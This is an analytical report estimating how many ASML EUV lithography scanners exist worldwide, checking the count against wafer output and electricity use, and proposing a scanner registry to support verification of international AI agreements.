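| Israel | 0 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Mainland China | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| **World** | **335** | **350** | **365** | |

The world range is the realistic range from the installed-base count, not the sum of the columns. The table again leaves out the High-NA machine in ASML's Veldhoven laboratory.

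Taiwan and South Korea together have 280 machines, or 80% of the total. The 2025 sales figures are compatible with this, since they attribute at least 28 of that year's 48 scanners to the two countries. The combined total is more certain than the split between the two countries, as it is for TSMC and Samsung.

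## Checking the count against chip output and electricity

Every count so far starts from ASML's deliveries, so an error in the delivery figures would carry over to the totals for owners and countries. Chip output provides a check that does not depend on ASML's sales accounts, because analysts can estimate how many scanners a fab needs from the number of wafers it processes. This method is rougher and relies on figures that chipmakers rarely publish.

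### From wafers to machines

Multiplying the wafers a fab starts each month by the EUV layers on each wafer gives the number of passes through a scanner. Dividing that by the passes one scanner completes in a month gives the number of machines:

machines = (wafer starts per month × EUV layers per wafer) ÷ (wafers per hour × hours per month × effective use)

A scanner's effective use is the share of its rated output that it achieves over the month, after losses to repairs, waiting time, test wafers and repeated exposures.

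A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, each with 20 EUV layers, needs 2 million scanner passes a month. A scanner rated at 160 wafers an hour could complete 115,200 passes in a 720-hour month if it never stopped. At 55% effective use it completes 63,360, so the fab needs about 32 scanners. It would need about 39 at 45% and 25 at 70%.

A 10% error in any input changes the answer by roughly 10%, so the input with the widest range of plausible values matters most. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while keeping the others as in the example.

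| Input | Example | Range | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 160 | 230 to 105 | 22–48 |
| EUV layers | 20 | 15 to 25 | 24–39 |
| Effective use | 55% | 70% to 45% | 25–39 |
| Wafer starts per month | 100,000 | 80,000 to 120,000 | 25–38 |
| Hours per month | 720 | 744 to 720 | 31–32 |

Speed has the widest range of the inputs, and the estimate multiplies it by effective use. A fab would need 17 scanners with the fastest machines at 70% effective use, or 59 with the slowest at 45%. An analyst who knows how many wafers a scanner actually exposes in a day doesn't need to estimate speed or effective use.

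Few EUV layer counts are public. In 2020, Chen's *Revisiting how many EUV wafers per day* put the number of layers at 15 for TSMC's 5-nanometre process and about nine for Samsung's 7-nanometre process. Another participant in the same SemiWiki forum discussion cited ASML projections of 10 to 20 layers for logic chips and two to six for memory. At two to six layers, 100,000 memory wafers a month would need only three to nine scanners. A memory maker can therefore process far more wafers than a logic maker with the same number of scanners.

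### Why the rated speed is too high

Fabs often use a higher exposure dose than the one at which ASML rates a scanner. In *Can You Trust Semiconductor Capital Equipment Firms?*, Patel (2022) accused ASML of overstating throughput by assuming a dose of 20 mJ/cm², and cited hearsay that Samsung used as much as 60 mJ/cm² in production. ASML rates newer Low-NA models at 30 mJ/cm². The effect of a different dose on throughput is easy to estimate.

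The NXE:3400C is rated at 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 mJ/cm² and processes 136 an hour at 30 mJ/cm², according to the energy tables in ASML's annual report (2025). Each wafer therefore takes 21.2 seconds at a dose of 20 and 26.5 seconds at 30, so the extra 10 mJ/cm² adds 5.3 seconds. At that rate, exposure at a dose of 20 takes about 10.6 seconds. The other 10.6 seconds go to steps such as moving and aligning the wafer, which take the same time at any dose.

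If the NXE:3600D needs the same 10.6 seconds for those steps, it spends the other 11.9 of its 22.5 seconds per wafer on exposure at its rated dose of 30. At a dose of 60, exposure would take 23.8 seconds, and the machine would process about 105 wafers an hour instead of 160. The fab in the example would then need 48 machines instead of 32.

New models may also run below their rated throughput for a while. When ASML measured the energy use of a High-NA EXE:5000A in 2025, the machine processed 53 wafers an hour because it could not yet reach its full rate of 110.

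Downtime lowers output further. In 2019 AnandTech reported that EUV scanners were available about 75% of the time on average, or 85% at customers that postponed ASML's frequent updates. Chen attributed much of the downtime to tin from the light source, which built up on the mirror that collects the light. Cleaning the mirror took a few days every couple of weeks. Newer machines are probably more reliable. An available scanner also sometimes waits for wafers or runs tests, so at 75% availability, 55% effective use would already require it to expose wafers at full speed for almost three quarters of its available time.

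ASML's 2019 planning rule, which Chen also used, was one scanner per EUV layer for every 45,000 wafer starts a month. The NXE:3400B, the main model at the time, could process 112 wafers an hour at a dose of 30 mJ/cm², or 80,640 in a 720-hour month. The rule therefore implies 56% effective use, close to the 55% in the example.

An analyst can easily count the effect of dose twice. If they calculate effective use by comparing real output with rated speed, the result already includes the loss from higher doses, so they should not also lower the rated speed to account for it.

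### TSMC's wafers and TSMC's machines

TSMC is the best company to check the count against, because its capacity is frequently reported and it owns more scanners than anyone else. According to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026), TSMC started nearly 150,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the first half of 2026 and could reach 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter. It started 50,000 to 60,000 2-nanometre wafers a month, which could rise to more than 80,000.

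The 5-nanometre figure needs a different source, and the research organisation Epoch AI provides one. It divided TSMC's revenue from each process by estimated wafer prices, and estimated that 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers of the 3- to 5-nanometre generations were made worldwide in roughly the year to August 2025, about 90% of them by TSMC. That makes 240,000 to 260,000 a month for TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* cites reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity was around 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. If it grew steadily to 150,000, it would have been about 105,000 in early 2025, which leaves 135,000 to 155,000 for 5 nanometres. TSMC has been converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production, so 130,000 is a reasonable guess for late 2026.

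The layer counts for the newer processes are also estimates. Patel wrote that the number of process steps rises by 35% to 45% from 5 to 3 nanometres. If EUV layers increased in proportion, the 15 at 5 nanometres would become 20 to 22 at 3 nanometres. The calculation below uses 20 for both newer processes.

| TSMC process | Wafer starts per month | EUV layers | Passes per month | Machines at 160 an hour and 55% |
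|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 180,000 | 20 | 3.60 million | 57 |
| 2 nm | 80,000 | 20 | 1.60 million | 25 |
| 5 nm | 130,000 | 15 | 1.95 million | 31 |
| **Total** | **390,000** | | **7.15 million** | **113** |

This is far below the 190 machines listed for TSMC in the count by owner. Either TSMC has fewer than 190 scanners, or it needs more of them to make these wafers than calculated here.

Part of the gap arises because TSMC has to install scanners before it can use them. It expects its 2-nanometre capacity to grow by 70% a year until 2028, and half a year's growth from 80,000 wafers would need about eight more machines. Other scanners are used for research, for the next process or for the 6-nanometre process, which uses EUV for a few layers.

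The inputs could also be too low. If the two newer processes used 25 layers instead of 20, TSMC would need 20 more machines. SemiWiki mentions estimates of up to 140,000 2-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, and the extra 60,000 would need another 19 machines. Forecasts of 80,000 to 100,000 are more common. Tom's Hardware gets about 90,000 by adding 45% to the reported 60,000 for 3 nanometres. But TrendForce describes the 45% as a comparison of first-year output, and a year's output is a poor guide to capacity at the end of that year.

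The most likely explanation for the rest is that the scanners do less work than the example assumes. ASML's rule of 45,000 wafers per layer implies that TSMC needs 159 machines, even though many of TSMC's scanners are faster than those of 2019. TSMC would need all 190 only if they ran at an average of 33% of their rated speed.

### Wafers exposed

ASML's totals of exposed wafers show whether such a low figure is realistic. According to ASML's *2021 Annual Report*, its EUV scanners had exposed 26 million wafers by the end of 2020 and more than 59 million by the end of 2021, so they exposed about 33 million that year.

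The 33 million figure must count passes rather than separate wafers, so a wafer with 15 EUV layers evidently counts 15 times. That many separate wafers would be about ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the world's 2025 output of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers.

If shipping and assembly took four months, an average of about 90 scanners were at customers' sites during 2021. Each exposed about 1,000 wafers a day, or 42 an hour. That is 31% of the NXE:3400C's speed at a dose of 30 and 37% of the NXE:3400B's. An average of 33% for TSMC in 2026 is therefore possible, though it would mean that TSMC uses its scanners no more fully today than the whole industry did five years ago.

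TSMC probably does better, since far more machines were in heavy use by 2022 and some customers used theirs more in 2025. If TSMC averaged 40%, the 7.15 million passes would need 155 machines. Research, extra layers and machines installed ahead of time would have to account for the other 35. That is plausible, but it makes the lower half of TSMC's range of 170 to 205 somewhat more likely than the upper half.

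The wafer totals also set a minimum for the number of machines in the world. Only 15 machines exposed more than half a million wafers in 2021. If those 15 averaged 700,000, they exposed 10.5 million. The remaining 22.5 million required at least 45 other machines, at no more than half a million each, for a total of at least 60 working scanners that year. This minimum is consistent with the count of 90 from ASML's shipments but far too low to confirm it.

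Figures for 2020 give a similar daily output. Chen took a quarterly total of about 5.5 million wafers from an ASML graph and divided it by 55 machines, which gives 1,111 wafers a day per machine. AnandTech's yearly figures add up to about 4.4 million wafers by late 2019. Subtracting these from the 26 million at the end of 2020 leaves almost 22 million for 2020, or about 1,070 a day for each of about 55 assembled machines. This second estimate is probably a little high, because AnandTech's article appeared before the end of 2019 and the subtraction may therefore count some 2019 wafers as 2020 output.

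Wafer totals are almost useless for checking the number of High-NA machines. Customers had six of these machines by the end of 2025, and ASML reports that they had run more than 400,000 wafers on them by then. A single EXE:5000 could process that many in five months at its full rated speed. Research machines are used for experiments much of the time, and their number depends on how many companies want one.

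### How analysts do it

Commercial analysts use the same formula with much more detailed inputs. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Fab Equipment Model*, a spreadsheet with monthly updates and forecasts to 2028, starts from the wafer capacity of each chipmaker and process. It then lists the lithography steps for each layer and calculates the scanners needed from each scanner model's throughput, uptime and rework rate (the share of wafers that need a second exposure). Every quarter, SemiAnalysis compares its estimates of equipment sales with suppliers' results and chipmakers' capital spending. An earlier version, the *Wafer Fab Model*, also broke lithography sales down by chipmaker and process, which would help count scanners by owner.

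The public descriptions explain the structure of these models but give none of the important numbers. SemiAnalysis sells its model to institutions separately from its newsletter, so outsiders cannot see how many EUV layers it assigns to TSMC's 3-nanometre process or what uptime it assumes. As the TSMC example shows, assuming a different effective use can change the estimate by dozens of machines. The quarterly comparison with suppliers' results is a good test of total sales, but the total can be right even if the split between chipmakers is wrong.

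TechInsights works more from individual fabs. Its *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026), a series on TSMC's newest processes, combines the firm's cost model with a database of fabs for 300-millimetre wafers, the standard size for advanced chips. One part covers the sites that make 5-nanometre chips, and another compares modelled investment and depreciation with TSMC's published figures. The comparison is a useful test because scanners are among a fab's most expensive equipment, but TSMC's figures also include buildings and every other machine. If TSMC had ten fewer scanners than in the model and had spent the money on etching equipment, the totals could still match. Only paying customers can see the fab-level data, and the public summaries do not mention scanner counts.

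Chen's 2020 estimate is much simpler and easy to follow. Chen assumed that TSMC and Samsung had about 30 EUV scanners each and used ASML's planning rule to calculate how many layers they could print. For Samsung, with a target of 150,000 wafers a month, the result was nine layers, as Chen had expected. For TSMC, with 60,000 5-nanometre wafers, it was 22 or 23, well above the reported 15.

After another forum member questioned the assumptions, Chen lowered the machine counts. Only 57 scanners of the NXE:3400 generation existed, and a few had gone to Intel and GlobalFoundries, so TSMC and Samsung could not have had 30 each. Chen also lowered the estimate of Samsung's possible output to 100,000 wafers a month with 30 machines, or 80,000 with 24, assuming each machine ran at a slower 1,000 wafers a day. A third participant thought Samsung's EUV capacity for logic would not exceed 40,000 that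 year.

The nine layers calculated for Samsung are weak confirmation of the rule, because the machine count and wafer target behind them were probably both too high, and the two errors partly cancelled out. The same rule gives TSMC 20 machines for its 5-nanometre wafers (60,000 × 15 ÷ 45,000), but TSMC's stated share of the world total implied about 31 in mid-2020. The formula fell short in 2020 too, probably because TSMC also used scanners for 7-nanometre chips and research.

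### Electricity

A scanner's power consumption is in one respect a better basis for counting than its output, because it varies much less between models. ASML publishes these measurements:

| Model | Measured in | Power (MW) | Wafers per hour | Energy per pass (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 2018 | 1.44 | 112 | 12.8 |
| NXE:3400C | 2020 | 1.31 | 136 | 9.6 |
| NXE:3600D | 2023 | 1.23 | 160 | 7.7 |
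| NXE:3800E | 2025 | 1.26 | 230 | 5.5 |
| EXE:5000A | 2025 | 1.37 | 53 | 25.8 |

The Low-NA speeds are for a dose of 30 mJ/cm² and the High-NA speed is for 50 mJ/cm². Hourly output doubled from the NXE:3400B to the NXE:3800E, while power use fell by 13%.

Press reports often give a lower power draw for Low-NA machines than ASML does. Tom's Hardware's *Analyst firm raises alarm about EUV chipmaking tools* cites TechInsights' maximums of 1.17 megawatts for Low-NA and 1.4 for High-NA. ASML's figure may be higher because it includes the electricity equivalent of cooling and gas supplies. The 350 scanners in this census would draw about 410 megawatts at 1.17 each, or 440 at ASML's 1.26.

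The same article contains a unit error that must be corrected before its figures can be used for a count. It says that fabs with EUV scanners will consume "54,000 gigawatts" a year by 2030, but gigawatts measure power, and the correct unit for a year's energy consumption is the gigawatt-hour. Consuming 54,000 gigawatt-hours in a year means drawing an average of 6.2 gigawatts. A draw of 54,000 gigawatts would be almost 19 times the world's average electricity use, based on the article's figure for 2021.

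The 54,000 gigawatt-hours cover everything in those fabs, and scanners account for only about 11%. TechInsights forecasts that the scanners alone will use 6,100 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of about 700 megawatts. At 1.17 megawatts each, that corresponds to 595 machines running constantly. BofA's shipment forecasts would bring the total shipped to about 580 by the end of 2028, so the total may well pass 595 before 2030.

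Estimating the number of scanners in a fab from its electricity use is harder. TechInsights expects 59 fabs with EUV by 2030, which would use an average of 915 gigawatt-hours a year each. If 11% of that goes to scanners, the average fab has about ten. But the share surely differs between a memory fab with a few EUV layers and a logic fab with 20. The same electricity use would imply seven scanners at 8% and 12 or 13 at 14%.

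Scanners also use less power when they are not exposing wafers. ASML found that turning off the laser that drives the light source immediately saves about 400 kilowatts, and it plans to let scanners do this for short intervals during operation. A fab that adopts this feature could therefore use less electricity without removing any scanners. Multiplying wafers by the energy per pass, however, understates electricity use, because ASML measures that figure at full speed. At the NXE:3400C's 9.6 kilowatt-hours each, the 33 million passes of 2021 would use about 320 gigawatt-hours, enough to run only 28 scanners all year at 1.31 megawatts, although about 90 were in place.

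## How precise the count is, and what a registry would add

ASML has counted the world's EUV scanners but has not published the count. In April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked the company's leaders whether a scanner could have reached China despite the export ban. ASML then circulated a document among officials in Washington to show that none had. Bloomberg saw the document, and TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) reports its figures of 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned, with none in China.

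The two figures add up to 340 machines, which fits ASML's sales. ASML had recognised sales of 311 machines of the NXE:3400B generation or later by the end of 2025, and 343 by the end of June 2026. Adding the 21 older development machines brings those totals to 332 and 364. ASML wrote the document between the April meeting and the press reports of 19 June, when the total would have been around 350 to 360. So 10 to 20 machines already sold appear in neither figure, presumably because customers were still assembling them.

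Customers were adding about five machines a month, so the 314 would have grown to between 332 and 343 by late September, depending on the document's date. The census figure of 350 is therefore probably 7 to 18 machines (2% to 5%) too high.

The census counted too few retired machines, which explains about half of the excess. It assumed that six of the 21 development machines were still standing and that owners had scrapped three newer ones, which adds three machines to the total. With ASML's figure of 26 retired machines, the correction should instead subtract five (21 − 26), however the 26 divide between old and new models. That lowers the census by eight machines, or by six if the 26 include the two demonstration tools from 2006. The rest may be because assembly takes longer than the assumed four months, or because "in use" leaves out idle machines and those awaiting acceptance.

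ASML had an interest in reporting zero machines for China, but little reason to misstate the world total, which anyone could check against its accounts. About 340 is therefore a better single estimate for late September than 350. The figures by owner and country still add up to 350, but scaling them down by 3% would change each by much less than its margin of error.

### The error budget

The margins of error grow quickly from the world total to the individual machine:

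| Level | Likely error in machines | Per cent | Largest cause | What more public research could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World total | ±15 | 4% | Unknown time between shipment and assembly | Reduce it to about ±5, given a dated total from ASML |
| Owner | ±18 for TSMC and for Samsung, ±6 for SK hynix, ±8 for Micron | 9%, 25%, 22% and over 60% | No recent count for the two largest owners | Reduce it by half or more for the largest owners, if TSMC updates its share |
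| Site | ±5 to ±8 at sites such as Leixlip and TSMC's in Arizona | 50% to 65% | Chipmakers publish no counts | Help at small or isolated sites |
| Serial number | All machines | 100% | Only ASML and the owners have the numbers | Almost nothing |

A machine wrongly assigned to one owner is missing from another's count, so the owners' errors are linked. Samsung's figure is what remains after subtracting every other owner's machines from the world total, so it includes the errors in all those counts. If those errors and the error in the world total are independent, adding their squares and taking the square root gives an error of about ±27 machines, or a range of 43 to 97. Samsung's older purchases rule out the bottom of that range, since it probably had about 45 machines by the end of 2023. But the upper limit of 90 in the ownership table may be slightly too low.

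Lowering the world total to 340 raises the same problem. Taking all ten machines from Samsung would leave it with 60, but nothing in ASML's document suggests that Samsung's count in particular was too high. Reducing each owner's fleet in proportion to its size is more sensible, and would take about five machines from TSMC and two from Samsung.

Fewer machines are assigned to the wrong owner than the ranges for individual owners suggest. If each owner's count is off by half its likely error, the errors add up to about 33 machines. That sum includes each misassigned machine twice, once as a surplus and once as a shortage, so about 17 machines, or 5% of the total, are listed under the wrong owner.

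That compares well with what outsiders know about AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has also identified the facilities that house 15% of the chips. The scanner count is less precise about location. The sites are well known, but public reports tie fewer than ten machines, under 3% of the total, to a particular site.

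### What size of error matters

An error of 15 machines is just under a third of the 48 that ASML sold in 2025, so it is equivalent to getting the date of the count wrong by almost four months. This hardly matters to an investor or someone forecasting chip supply, because the uncertainty about how intensively fabs use their scanners is several times larger.

The same 15 machines could equip a substantial fab. They could handle about 47,500 wafer starts a month, assuming 160 wafers an hour, 55% effective use and 20 EUV layers per wafer. That is slightly less than TSMC's entire 2-nanometre production in the first half of 2026. An average fab with EUV may have about ten scanners, so the world total could be off by a whole fab's worth without anyone noticing.

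Even one machine could matter to an agreement that limits AI computing power. Under the same assumptions, a single scanner could print the EUV layers of about 3,170 wafers a month. Each wafer has room for roughly 60 of the largest AI chips, so if half of them work, that is about 95,000 working chips a month. At the 1,000 exposures a day that scanners averaged in 2021, the total would be about half that.

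Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, which corresponds to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. One scanner could expose the wafers for that many chips in three days to a week, though the owner would still need all the other equipment of a fab, and finishing the chips would take months. An NXE:3800E prints about 44% more wafers an hour than its predecessor, so losing track of one is that much worse.

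An outsider's estimate can reveal a missing machine only where the expected number is small and well known. If Rapidus's fab in Hokkaido had one documented scanner and inspectors found none, the problem would be obvious without a registry. Mainland China is similar, because the expected number of ASML machines is zero and proof of a single one would show a discrepancy. An estimate would also expose a very large discrepancy, such as a declared world total of 280.

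The census would not be precise enough for TSMC, whose estimated count has a range of 35 machines, or for any large fab in Taiwan or South Korea. It also could not have settled the dispute between Lutnick and ASML, because its total differs from ASML's figure by 7 to 18 machines, and one diverted scanner would not be detectable within that difference.

### Who already has the list

ASML says it could settle such questions from its own records. The company told Tom's Hardware that it knows the location of every EUV machine it has ever built (*ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*). Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had made the same claim in an interview reposted by AIChief, saying that every machine was either in use with a customer and tracked, or had come back to ASML dismantled.

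The claim is credible because ASML stays involved with a scanner for its whole working life. Its engineers assemble the machines, maintain them constantly and supply spare parts, and each job leaves a record tied to a particular machine. The scanners also send data to ASML. According to TechSpot, the document for Washington states that the company automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity", and that customers cannot move a scanner without ASML's help.

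An alarm about a lost connection shows that a machine has stopped communicating, but not where it is. Someone has to visit the fab to find out. No outside body has published an audit of ASML's tracking, and the company made its most detailed claims about it while defending itself against an accusation.

There is less evidence that ASML can switch machines off. In May 2024 the Taipei Times (2024) carried a Bloomberg report in which two unnamed people said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could disable the machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Even if the report is accurate, a remote shut-off would not replace a registry, because it could stop a machine from printing chips but would not show inspectors who has the machine or whether someone is taking it apart.

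The Dutch licensing authority has a less complete list. ASML (2025) told the television programme *Nieuwsuur* that it applies for a licence whenever a shipment from the Netherlands needs one. The Dutch government told parliament in 2024 that it assesses each application by the type of goods, their stated use and the end user. The authority should therefore know the intended buyer of most licensed scanners, while outsiders have to guess. But its records leave out about 14 machines in Ireland and Belgium, which needed no licence, and may not show later moves between fabs.

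Together, the chipmakers' own lists would cover nearly every machine ASML has delivered and provide an independent check on ASML's records.

### Making a baseline registry

The first step in building a registry would be to set a date for the count and define the states a machine can be in: in transit, under assembly, in place, in storage or dismantled. Without both, two lists compiled in good faith would differ for the same reasons public totals do.

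ASML would then declare every EUV scanner it has ever built, with its serial number, model, owner and location. The list should include the 26 decommissioned machines, because a machine that everyone believes to be scrap is the easiest to lose track of. It should also include machines that ASML has sold but not delivered. Tom's Hardware reports that the one EUV scanner China's SMIC has bought is still in the Netherlands, so a list of installed machines would leave it out.

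The owners would declare their machines separately, without seeing ASML's list. Inspectors would then match the two by serial number.

| Result of the match | Possible explanations | What inspectors would do |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists, same site | Machine in place | Include it in the inspections |
| On both lists, different sites | Unreported move, or a warehouse address | Visit both sites |
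| On ASML's list only | Machine in crates, recent resale, or missing machine | Follow the shipping papers and the last service visit |
| On an owner's list only | Second-hand purchase, or an error in a serial number | Check the numbers on the main modules |

A match can still be wrong if ASML and an owner make the same false declaration, so inspectors would have to see the machines. Checking a random sample is cheaper than checking them all, but it works well only when many entries are false:

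| False entries among 350 | Machines to inspect for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 48 |
| 10 | 90 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 1 | 333 |

If a single machine matters, inspecting only a sample saves almost no work. Inspectors would do better to check every scanner once for the baseline, which is practical for about 350 machines in a few dozen fabs. Sampling would be more useful in later years, when inspectors could choose machines without warning and combine the results with ASML's service records.

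After the starting date, the registry would need rules for recording changes. An owner would announce a move in advance, and both ASML and the receiving site would confirm the arrival within a set time. New machines would enter the registry when they left ASML's factory and count as in transit until the last crate had arrived. In July, for example, DigiTimes (2026) reported that parts of a High-NA machine had reached the research centre in Albany.

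Scrapping a scanner needs stricter rules than moving one, because tracking ends when the scanner is scrapped. Inspectors could require ASML to take back the optics and the light source, or could watch their destruction. The registry should also record field upgrades, since they affect output.

Public estimates would still be useful once a registry existed. If ASML declared 20 fewer machines than its accounts imply, inspectors would know to look for an explanation.

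### What proposals for AI agreements assume

Most proposals for verifying an international agreement on AI deal mainly with chips and much less with the machines that make them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production, but only three include inspections of chip fabs and two include export controls on fab equipment. The comparison tables have no category for a registry of fab equipment.

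They think new chips can be controlled today because the supply chain is so concentrated. If monitoring failed, the parties could stop production at the few fabs and suppliers involved. They also think frontier AI chips cannot be made secretly at present, because the fabs required are too large and complex to hide. They expect secret production to become easier as dangerous AI systems need less computing power, and they suggest that tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips would then strengthen the controls.

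One of the eight proposals, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), does include equipment. It lists tracking critical equipment and components among the ways to make computing power traceable. It compares verification to a tax audit, in which officials check past records for violations. But a tax auditor starts with a tax return, and nobody has yet filed the equivalent for scanners. The comparison does not cover how to produce the first one.

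In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose first locating AI chips, through self-reporting and physical inspection or by monitoring fabs, and then tracking them with cameras or with security features on the chips. The same two steps would suit scanners, and the first would be far easier with 350 large machines than with 20 million chips.

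The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for continuous on-site verification, including by human inspectors, at declared groups of chips. This verification depends heavily on declarations. So does the approach Koopmanschap and Barten describe, in which most existing chips come under control when a country joins and declares them. Inspectors who visit only declared sites can confirm that a declaration is correct, but not that it includes everything.

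Blue Lantern, an American programme described in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), may be the best existing model for adding new scanners to a registry. Under the programme, the State Department checks buyers of American defence equipment before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. A scanner registry could use the same three checks, although they would not help register machines delivered years ago.

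### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have had to verify a first inventory many times. When a country without nuclear weapons accepts full safeguards, it gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an initial report on all its nuclear material. Inspectors then measure the declared material to check that the report is correct, and look for signs of undeclared material to check that it is complete.

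Completeness has been harder to verify. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. South Africa had already dismantled its nuclear weapons when it submitted its first inventory in 1991. Inspectors had to use years of operating records to reconstruct how much enriched uranium the country had made.

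A scanner registry would have two advantages over accounting for nuclear material. Scanners are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas inspectors have to weigh and analyse plutonium, always with some error. A single foreign company also built every scanner on the list and can say where each one went, while inspectors in South Africa had no such seller to ask because countries made much of their nuclear material themselves.

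The IAEA also has a standard for how much missing material matters. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a country to make a first bomb, allowing for losses. The equivalent for scanners would probably be one machine, but no agreement has defined it.

The comparison fails in other respects. Treaties give IAEA inspectors a right of access, but no treaty gives anyone a right to count scanners. The agency's methods also suit material that stays put. The draft AI treaty cites the more than 23,000 seals the agency has installed at nuclear facilities, but a seal is most useful on something nobody needs to open. Scanners run around the clock and engineers open them regularly, so a registry would have to rely more on service records, cameras and repeated visits.

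A direct parallel to North Korea's case would be a country that built its own EUV scanner. The machine would not be on any of ASML's lists, so matching serial numbers would never reveal it, and inspectors would have to look for the fab instead.

### Objections to a registry

Chipmakers would object that the list reveals their production capacity to competitors. An inspectorate could keep the details confidential and publish only a world total. Totals by country would reveal too much in some places, since Ireland's total would be Intel's. Each owner could also publish a digital fingerprint of its list, a short code from which nobody can reconstruct the contents. If the owner later changed an entry, the code would no longer match. The inspectors would still see the secrets, however, and some owners may not accept that.

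A second worry is that the registry would depend on ASML's honesty and record-keeping. Separate declarations by the owners would reduce this dependence, as would records from Carl Zeiss, which DigiTimes describes as the exclusive supplier of the optics for EUV machines. If Zeiss had delivered more sets of optics than there were machines on the list, the extra sets would have to be in stock, in repair or in an unlisted machine. But ASML, Zeiss and most of the owners are based in countries allied with the United States, so a government outside that group might still want its own inspectors present.

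Host governments may be harder to persuade than companies. Wasil and colleagues note that countries may see inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty, and that their willingness to accept them will depend on how much they distrust each other and fear AI. The Dutch government is already wary of outside pressure. *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it raised concerns about the Match Act, a US bill that could force allies to adopt American export controls on China. That dispute is about who sets the rules, so a registry under Dutch or international control might meet less resistance than an American one.

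Taiwan is the hardest case because it has more than half of the scanners and most governments do not recognise it as a state. China would be unlikely to sign a treaty with it as an equal party. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities although Taiwan is not a member, which is a precedent for working around this. China would also have no ASML EUV scanners to declare, so the other countries would open their fabs without getting the same in return. They would probably demand access to Chinese fabs that use DUV machines, which would make the agreement much broader than a scanner registry.

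The last objection is that someone could assemble a machine from parts that the registry does not cover. Tom's Hardware considers this impossible because a scanner has 100,000 components and weighs 180 tons. That is a good argument against a secret copy in the near future, but a weaker one over ten years, especially for a government that can also make some of the parts itself. Used parts circulate in large numbers. Across all its products, ASML reuses 90% of the parts returned by customers and its own factories. A registry could list each machine's optics, light source and wafer stages by their own serial numbers, though it could not track every valve and cable.

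American officials who spoke to Bloomberg accused ASML of exporting components and special equipment for transporting EUV machines. They did not show their evidence or claim to have proof of a complete scanner in China, and ASML denies the accusation. A registry of complete machines could confirm that all of them are where they should be, but it would not show whether ASML had exported the components or transport equipment.
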